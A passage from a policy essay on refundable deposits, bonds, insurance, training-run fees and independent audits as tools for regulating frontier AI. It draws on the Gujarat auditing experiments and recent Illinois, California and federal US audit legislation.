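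### Why inspectors' judgment matters

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested a more traditional solution, sending government inspectors more often. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, which has the same title, the researchers divided 960 highly polluting plants in Gujarat into a treatment group of 481 and a comparison group of 479. The treatment guaranteed each plant one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, an average of about three a year.

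The extra visits were assigned at random, so officials could not choose which plants in the treatment group received them. Although inspections more than doubled, plants became only slightly more compliant. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect mainly to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves.

Suppose 5 of 100 plants are extreme violators and the regulator has 20 inspections to spare. If it chooses plants at random, it will reach one of the five on average. If officials know even roughly which plants are dirtiest, they might reach three or four, and these are also the plants most likely to face a serious penalty.

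The researchers modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect and estimated the model's main parameters from the experiment. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. In the simulations, inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

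This is a good argument against replacing inspectors with auditors who visit every company on a fixed schedule. Assigning auditors at random worked well because plants could no longer choose their own, but selecting plants at random made no use of what officials knew about them. A deposit scheme could keep both advantages by requiring every company to be audited while leaving officials free to investigate the worst cases.

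Officials' judgment could still improve. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of that information.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of American workplace safety, suggests that statistical predictions can also help regulators choose which sites to inspect. Using inspections that OSHA, the federal safety agency, had assigned at random, the study found that an inspection reduced serious injuries and illnesses by an average of 9% over the following five years. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented 66% more injuries at inspected sites, without raising costs, by visiting the workplaces where machine learning predicted inspections would help most. The study tested where to send inspectors rather than how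 to pay auditors.

### What happened after the experiment

Gujarat adopted much of the tested system. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the regulator issued new audit guidelines in January 2015 that included random assignment of auditors, central payment or fixed fees, and random checks by independent technical staff. IGC, a research organization, had helped fund the experiment.

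India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 go less far. They provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The environment ministry intends the audits to supplement regulators' own monitoring. But companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Experts told the outlet that the scheme's integrity would depend on the auditors' independence.

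*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditing move away from direct financial dependence on the audited companies before the industry grows much larger. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Frequent random reassignment may be less practical in such a specialized field. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to understand a client, as in financial auditing.

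## Setting the amount when the harm has no precedent

American regulators set many clean-up bonds too low even for oil wells, which contractors routinely plug. For harms that have never happened, Perrings proposed a bond that starts at the worst loss the regulator can conjecture and falls as research rules out the worst possibilities.

### A bond that shrinks as research advances

Perrings wrote about activities so new that there is no record from which to estimate the probabilities of their outcomes, or even to list all the outcomes that are possible. Watching the activity reveals some harms, but only after they have begun, as happened with the drug thalidomide. The alternative is to do the research first, but companies have little reason to pay for it if the harm would fall on other people years later.

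Most new activities resemble older ones in some respects, so Perrings divides the possible loss in two. Let E be the expected loss from the familiar part of the activity, which past data can estimate, and let C be the largest conjectured loss from the unfamiliar part. Both are present values, and E includes an allowance for the cost of bearing risk. The bond W is

W = G(E + C),

where G is a function that is zero when the total loss is zero and rises with it. In the simplest case, the bond equals E + C. The conjectured loss covers only the uncertainty that past data leave unresolved, so the bond does not count the same loss twice.

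A familiar harm of $100 million with a one-in-ten chance adds $10 million to E, before any allowance for risk. If $100 million is instead the worst loss anyone can conjecture, and nobody can put a probability on it, the whole amount goes into C. This is harsh, but Perrings thought that assigning odds would assume knowledge nobody has. Even treating every outcome as equally likely requires a complete list of outcomes. He also assumed that society dislikes risk, and noted that a society that enjoyed it would look at the largest conjectured gain instead.

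The authority recalculates the bond in each period as evidence comes in. The table gives an illustrative sequence, in millions of dollars, for a company with a new industrial chemical. The last column assumes, as in the first section, that the company loses five percentage points of interest a year on the bond.

| Period | What research has established | E | C | Bond | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
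| 1 | Only what is known about similar chemicals | 20 | 480 | 500 | 25 |
| 2 | The chemical does not reach drinking water but does harm fish | 30 | 180 | 210 | 10.5 |
| 3 | The harm to fish is local and temporary | 35 | 40 | 75 | 3.75 |

The expected loss rises slightly because research lets the authority estimate part of what it had only conjectured. The bond still falls sharply, and a company that spends $10 million on research in the first period avoids losing $14.5 million in interest in the second. It can also expect to forfeit less and may be able to expand production. In Perrings's model, the company keeps paying for research until the cost of doing more exceeds the benefit.

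The incentive weakens if research might raise the bond. Suppose the company in the first period thinks a study is equally likely to lower its bond to $210 million or raise it to $830 million. The average bond would be $520 million, which would cost $26 million a year, more than the $25 million the company already pays. The company would do better not to commission the study, or to hide a result that would raise the bond.

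A good reason to start from the worst case is that if the first estimate is pessimistic enough, research can hardly raise the bond, so the company has little to fear from it. But if the authority lacks imagination, or accepts the company's own view of the worst case, the company loses much of its incentive to do research. Perrings also recognized that some effects take longer to appear than the project lasts. Research may then reveal nothing in time to adjust the bond, so a fixed one may be reasonable, though neither kind of bond would rule out surprises.

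### Proving that no harm will occur

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) developed the idea into a broader alternative to environmental regulation. A company would pay direct charges for known damage and deposit an amount equal to the current best estimate of the largest future damage it might cause. The deposit would earn interest in escrow. The company would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it could prove that the suspected damage had not occurred or would not occur. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate the people harmed.

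Costanza and Perrings argued that existing rules led to legal confrontation and drew the government into the inner workings of firms. A bond would give the company its own reason to find out how dangerous its activity was. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, studied how such a system affected the behavior of players running a simulated firm. Such a game can test whether people respond to the incentive, but not whether real companies could raise the money.

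Companies would have difficulty raising the money for the bond, because the bond is largest when people know least about the possible harm. A start-up with a new technology would have to post a larger bond than an established company with a familiar technology, and might have to wait decades to prove that a slow-acting harm would never occur.

The authority's incentives are also a problem, because it both decides how bad the worst case is and holds the money. It can always imagine one more danger that the company has not ruled out. The company cannot fully protect itself by contract, because neither side can write a release condition for a harm that nobody has thought of. Perrings saw the bond partly as a substitute for such a contract. He expected direct contracts to replace it as research made the possible effects specific enough to write down.

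Applying the formula literally to frontier AI would require an impossibly large deposit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. With the same five-point gap, a $100 billion deposit would cost $5 billion a year in lost interest. No sum would be enough for human extinction, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

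A deposit that only enforces a rule can be set without estimating the possible harm, because its size depends on what the company would gain by cheating. The estimate matters when the money has to compensate victims or is meant to make the company investigate unknown dangers.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

The main financial proposals for AI focus on paying for harm, so they draw money from investors, insurers, other developers or the state. None of them returns a developer's money when an auditor certifies its conduct.

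| Proposal | Who pays, and when | What changes the price | If no disaster occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Investors provide capital at the start; the developer pays them every year | An index of the developer's safety practices | Investors get their capital back |
| Indemnity fee | The developer pays the government for each training run | Computing power and experts' estimates of the risk | The government keeps the fee |
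| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays a regular premium | The insurer's inspections and risk models | The insurer keeps the premium |
| Industry mutual | Developers pay premiums to an insurer they own together | Inspections, risk models and scrutiny by other members | Any surplus goes back to the members |

Catastrophe bonds put investors' money at risk, not the developer's. In the version that AI Frontiers describes, the developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The investors get their money back if no catastrophe occurs, even if the developer skipped every safety test, and they lose money if one does occur, even if the developer passed every test. With a refundable deposit tied to testing, the developer would lose its deposit in the first case and get it back in the second.

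Any incentive for safety has to come from the developer's yearly payment. AI Frontiers proposes a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", which would work like a credit rating for safety. An industry consortium or standards body could compile the index from model evaluations and third-party audits. Regulators could also require developers to carry a minimum amount of cover as a condition of their license.

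AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their capital each year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would then pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the capital each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers calls this a floor and thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

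The calculation depends heavily on the 2% expected loss, which no loss record supports. If investors expected to lose 4% and wanted the same multiples, the rate would be 20% to 28%, and the same $50 million would support only about $180 million to $250 million. Even $500 million would cover just 0.5% of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe.

The reward for safety would also be modest. Suppose a developer with $100 million of cover improves its practices enough to cut its premium rate from 14% to 10%. It would save $4 million a year, so a $20 million safety program would take five years to pay for itself. The saving would rarely matter to a developer that could win a large market by releasing its model a few months early.

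Investors may not want the bonds. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, which makes ordinary catastrophe bonds a useful way to spread risk, but an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against those shares. It also argues that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

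That is possible, but investors might also refuse because they cannot judge what they are buying. Trout and colleagues note that frontier developers know far more about their systems than the market does, and that someone must still assess the risk, at considerable cost, before anyone can issue a bond. They estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. In their view, such bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing". The AI Frontiers proposal supports this view, since its safety index could not set a price without the audits.

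### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. AI Frontiers discusses several. Waiting for a court to award damages would tie the payment closely to the developer's responsibility, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit without permission, would release the money faster, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes over who caused what, but it would make careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests that the most practical early design may combine triggers, with a technical failure moving the money into escrow and a court deciding whether to release it.

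*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what insurers publicly say they cover, attributes the absence of such bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger. It mainly discusses the failure of a model that many insured businesses use, and notes that an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty version may not correspond to the losses. A popular model could go offline for a day and trigger the bond even though most customers had a backup. Or it could give subtly wrong answers for months, causing large losses without triggering the bond.

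Developers could instead write their own triggers and let investors judge them. Investors might demand a higher return if the wording were vague, and auditors could rate the developer's risk management for buyers who do not understand AI. But investors benefit from a narrow trigger, which makes them less likely to lose their money. A bond that pays only if a court finds that an AI system killed 10,000 people would be cheap for the developer and attractive to investors, but it would not help the victims of a smaller disaster. Somebody who represents the public would have to set a minimum definition of the trigger.

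Shared models also make losses harder to insure, because many customers can lose money at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, and a year with 30 would be extremely unusual. If all 1,000 use the same model and lose money only when it fails, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the general models that businesses use to build their AI products.

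Leung and colleagues find no insurance product that covers this accumulated loss across insurers. They expect simpler arrangements to appear first, such as businesses using more than one model provider and groups of similar businesses insuring one another. Catastrophe bonds come fifth on their list of six arrangements, ahead only of a government guarantee. There is little data on how often models fail, and more incidents are needed before a payout trigger for the bonds can be chosen.

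### A fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government promise to cover certain disasters itself, without investors or insurers. Every developer above a threshold of computing power would have to pay the government a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the estimated risk and with the computing power used, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

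A government agency would estimate how costly various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts would estimate their probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the experts put the chance that a training run leads to it at 0.1%. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. At 0.01%, the fee would be $10 million, and at 1%, it would be $1 billion. Honest disagreement among experts could therefore determine whether the fee is a minor expense or a reason to cancel the run.

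To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the group predicted that only 15% would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too.

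The survey would include developers, since they know things that outsiders do not. They could reveal what their private information implies about the risk without disclosing the information itself. They also have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, ensuring that independent experts form a large majority, and fining collusion heavily.

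The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but if they all overlook the same danger, they can still set the fee too low. Later results cannot quickly correct this error, because a true risk of one in a thousand will usually produce no disaster for years. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee gives a developer a reason to be careful only if care lowers it. Trout criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover. Regulators calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee. His sample survey question has a similar weakness, because it has experts estimate the likelihood of a disaster for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. To reward a developer's precautions, the survey would have to cover them, and the experts would need reliable evidence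 of them.

Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they considered useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, four developers that each gave $1 million would produce a $16 million project, with the government adding $12 million, while a single developer that gave $4 million would receive no match. This pays for research more directly than Perrings's bond, which relies on each company to study its own risks. Trout expects the program to produce better knowledge of risks and safer designs, which would make rules easier to write, but he does not intend it to fully replace regulation.

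### Insurance on the nuclear model

A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposes compulsory insurance for AI disasters that are large but still insurable. It would cover what Trout calls "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Within the supply chain, only the developer would be liable, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap its liability so that insurers could offer affordable cover.

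Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a liability cap need not make it more careless. Trout argues that a cap well above the company's own resources, together with compulsory insurance, would improve on the limit set by bankruptcy. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful.

Nuclear insurers provide the best evidence that cover of this kind can lead to real inspections. Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds. An insurer that approves a dangerous plant may have to pay for the accident, whereas the private verifiers of carbon credits had much less to lose from a bad certificate. But an insurer has no financial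 interest in preventing losses above the policy limit, and little reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace to its client.

According to the 2025 article, the size of the requirement affects whether insurers study the risk in advance. If many companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, several insurers would probably compete to sell it, but most would wait for claims data instead. Trout prefers to require at least $2 billion of cover from a few frontier developers, for catastrophes only. Insurers would not be allowed to exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

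He would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise, the largest technology companies could meet the requirement with their own money, much as coal companies did with self-bonds, and no outsider would check their work.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell that much cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million, but he would prefer to require four times that amount. If lawmakers imposed that requirement without arranging a supply of cover, they could halt frontier development, which he does not want, because nobody would sell the policies.

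Frontier developers could create a supply of insurance by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Because they would be insuring one another, each would have a financial reason to object to another's recklessness. Trout and colleagues consider this approach promising and cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by nuclear power companies. If developers refused to cooperate, Trout would have the government threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

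Members of the nuclear mutual must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. When a power company ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government's nuclear regulator, and brought about the dismissal of two top executives. The public regulator helped make this private discipline effective. Trout lists the constant threat of government action among the conditions that made the industry's self-regulation work.

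An AI mutual would start with few members and little money. If five developers each paid $100 million a year, it would need four years without a claim before it could pay out $2 billion, unless it bought cover from other insurers. The members would also be fierce competitors, reluctant to show one another their models and perhaps tempted to agree on lenient standards.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If the same layers applied to an AI disaster that cost $100 billion, the government would pay about $86.5 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures, transparency and premium payments in return for this coverage. It could also give insurers summary results from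 classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

Pricing remains difficult even with all these layers. Reviewing past catastrophes, Trout finds that insurers handled nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what kind of event to study. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared, and some cover then became scarce or much more expensive. He argues that governments did not foresee these events either, and that insurers can require specific precautions even when they cannot price a risk exactly. Cyber insurers, for instance, may require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password.

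Trout works for an AI insurer, which stands to benefit from compulsory insurance, but he writes in his paper on the nuclear model that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. He expects insurers to support public regulators by studying the risks, and even to lobby them for stricter rules.

### California's rule for self-driving cars

California already requires financial assurance for one AI product, autonomous vehicles. Under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, enacted in 2012, a manufacturer must show $5 million in coverage before testing them on public roads. The coverage can be insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance.

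The bond secures the manufacturer's ability to pay for injuries and damage. It supports safety rules only indirectly, because it does not depend on an auditor finding that the company tested its cars properly. A company with enough money can also self-insure and avoid scrutiny by a surety or insurer. Trout wants to close this loophole for frontier developers.

The law sets the same minimum for every manufacturer, regardless of how good its software is. A flat amount is workable here because courts and insurers have been pricing the harm from car crashes for about a century, and a single crash rarely injures more than a few people. But a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet at once, and $5 million might then cover very little of the damage.

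## American laws on AI audits

The newest American laws on frontier AI rely on auditors and do not require a deposit. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require audits of large developers and add adequacy assessments for the largest. California's rule for self-driving cars, by contrast, requires money in advance but no independent certificate.

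### Yearly compliance audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

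Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that train a general model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the rule by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

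From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, protects model weights, and manages the risks of using its models internally. It addresses catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk counts only if the model contributes to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

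The yearly audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies. It is a compliance audit, so a developer can make it easier to pass by promising less. For example, one that had promised dangerous-capability tests every three months could switch to yearly tests if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, but the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer follows its own procedure for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported each one to the state. This gap may be a drafting oversight, because the Act lets developers follow a federal law instead only if that law's audits also cover incident reporting.

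Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring outside specialists, roughly the combination Homewood and colleagues favored. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result.

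The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for documents that might help someone steal a model, but a developer that doesn't want to cooperate could also use them to slow the audit.

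The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods and how the auditor manages conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

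State officials can also request access to the report, but the Act again allows the developer to redact it. The Act exempts any unredacted version they hold from public-records requests, but does not clearly require the developer to provide one. The Illinois Attorney General might therefore have to decide whether to investigate a developer based on a report from which that developer has removed the most sensitive passages.

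The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first findings may not appear until late 2028 or later. A developer can also release a model before the auditor has examined it. A model released in February, for example, would have been on the market for ten months if the report came in December.

### What an Illinois developer can lose

A bad audit carries no automatic penalty. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the Act's main penalties, has to bring a civil case. A developer that breaks its own framework, misses its audit, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act.

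These are small sums for the companies involved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping tests that its framework promises. If the auditor catches 85% of such violations and the Attorney General successfully sues in half of those cases, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $425,000. The fine would have to be about 47 times larger before complying cost no more than violating the rule.

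The Act does not specify how to count violations, which greatly affects its strength. The total could be higher if a court counted each skipped test separately. Ten skipped tests could then cost up to $28 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine.

Skipping the audit might even be cheaper than having it. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, that would be twice the maximum fine for missing one the first time. Most large companies would probably still comply, because openly defying a safety law would worry their customers and investors. Publishing a bad audit report could hurt them for the same reason, and that risk may deter violations more than the fine does.

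From January 2027, developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing, and pay a fee to cover a share of Illinois's costs of running the scheme. The fee is normally non-refundable, so paying it gives a developer no further reason to comply with its framework. If Illinois held a refundable deposit instead, the developer would need a good report to recover its money, and the Attorney General would not have to start every case from scratch.

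### California regulates the auditors

California's two laws, signed on September 9, 2026, mainly govern who may call themselves an AI auditor. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From then on, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor checking compliance with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would presumably need to register.

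To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications, describes its services in up to 500 words, and explains which standards it uses and why its methods are trustworthy. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Registration does not test the auditor's skill. Once registered, however, the auditor must assign people who together have the skills for the job and keep its evidence for at least ten years.

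AB 1405 also requires the auditor to state in its report what it did not assess and identify any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a developer presented a review of a few documents as approval of its whole safety program, the report would show how little the auditor had seen. But the auditor gives this report to its client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

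SB 813 creates a more demanding status, the independent verification organization. By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop criteria for choosing auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, along with procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe the tests and methods they would use. The bill's final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lists grounds to consider for suspension, including conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Verification organizations must also report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

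SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. This weakens it as a safety measure, because the developers who most need an outside assessment have the least reason to ask for one.

### How the legal reward for audits shrank

California originally planned to offer developers much more for volunteering. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that opted in. Certification would protect these developers from liability when customers misused their models.

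An early version of California's SB 813 had a similar design. The state's Attorney General would have appointed private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. They would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

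By January 2026 the bill had dropped this presumption and instead proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, names Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. According to the California State Assembly, a later version would have had the commission publish two levels of standard, the lower for compliance with state law and the higher for safety practices that went well beyond it. The final law has no commission and leaves the agency to identify existing standards.

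The remaining legal benefit is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because this wording covers the fact of the audit rather than its result, even a developer with a poor report could cite the audit. The injured person might use the same report to argue that the developer knew about a danger and ignored it.

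Certification is worth less to developers under the final law than it would have been under the early bill. Suppose a developer faces a $500 million claim with a 40% chance of losing. If the early bill's presumption cut that chance to 25%, certification would save the developer an expected $75 million, so losing the certificate would resemble forfeiting a deposit. If the final law's softer wording cuts the chance only to 38%, the expected saving is $10 million. With a 2% chance of such a claim each year, certification would have been worth $1.5 million a year under the early bill. Under the final law it would be worth $200,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of the audit.

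There is a good argument for the smaller reward, because a strong presumption makes it harder for victims to recover their losses and is least fair to them when the certifier was careless. If developers could buy legal protection from whichever certifier had the easiest test, they would have the same reason to shop around that Gujarat's factories had. But if the reward is too small to change developers' decisions, there will be few audits, however reliable they are.

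California's policy may develop further. Executive Order N-9-26 is also relevant, and an expert group is due to report in November 2026, before the agency must set its criteria. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as preparation for future audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Neither the Illinois audits nor California's register will have started by then, so her prediction depends on legislators passing more laws.

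### What the independence rules leave out

The American rules deal with the obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor registered in California cannot audit systems it helped design or run. Its staff cannot seek a job with the client while working on the audit. They also cannot audit work for which they were materially responsible at the client during the previous 12 months. Designated verification organizations may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on their findings.

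Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after finishing an audit, but the final law lets an individual start negotiating for one as soon as their part in the audit is over. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer, where salaries may be far higher, has some reason not to annoy its managers. California also treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

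None of these rules changes who hires the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment did.

| Question | Illinois | California | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The developer | The company | A central fund |
| Can the fee depend on the findings? | No | No, for designated verification organizations | No, but accurate auditors earned more in the second year |
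| Does anyone routinely repeat the auditor's work? | No | No | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Is there a limit on consecutive years? | No | No | Three years, under the existing court rules |

An auditor that is paid the same fee whatever it finds can still have a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years if it is lenient, but only one year if it is strict. Leniency would then bring in an extra $8 million.

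The problem could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that specializes in frontier developers might have three or four, so losing one over a strict report could cost it a quarter of its income or more. An auditor of textile factories can replace a lost client from among thousands.

Public reports and the threat of removal from a register may offset some of this. California also protects employees of audit firms who report misconduct, and the Illinois Act protects developers' safety staff who report violations to officials. These employees might reveal a false certificate that nobody else would notice. But they must know about the problem and be willing to risk their careers, so they cannot replace routine repeat checks.

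### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would add an adequacy assessment. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. It went to two committees the same day and had seen no further action by September 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Illinois. Its financial tests are different, and PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarizes them as follows:

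| Category | Revenue in the previous 36 months | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | $5 billion | $10 billion |

A company that spends $2 billion on AI but has only $400 million in annual revenue would be subject to the federal audit but not the Illinois one. Covering such a company is sensible because a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it earns much. A company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending could meet the Illinois test but not the federal one.

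The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit, according to BillTrack50. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization to assess them continuously. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Lori Trahan's office, the organization would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Following a weak framework would therefore not be enough to satisfy the assessor.

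The Commerce Department would license these organizations, which would have to show technical ability and independence from the AI industry. It could revoke a license if an organization lost its independence or made a material misrepresentation. The US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of the bill's transparency and reporting rules. At the maximum rate, a violation that saved a developer $20 million would stop being profitable after 20 days. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, however long the violation lasts.

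Fathom supports the bill because it sets one public goal and lets licensed organizations compete to find better ways of testing whether developers meet it. This is a serious advantage over fixed legal rules, which would soon be out of date in a field where a test can become useless within a year. The office of Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, presents the bill as a single national standard that applies only to a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

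Competition among assessors works well only if the better ones win. Suppose one organization accepts a framework if it puts the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, while another insists on 1 in 100,000. Both can say they are applying the same legal goal, but a developer in a hurry would hire the first. Carbon verifiers also faced pressure to be lenient, even though they shared a rulebook. The Commerce Department could prevent this by defining "acceptable" more precisely, but then it would set many of the standards that the bill is meant to leave flexible.

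Fathom expects the government to revoke a license when an organization's work "does not hold up in the field". For catastrophic risks, that evidence may come too late. If an organization wrongly approves a developer that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster will happen for ten years, and the organization would look reliable throughout that time. Officials would need to repeat some assessments or investigate near misses to discover the mistake sooner.

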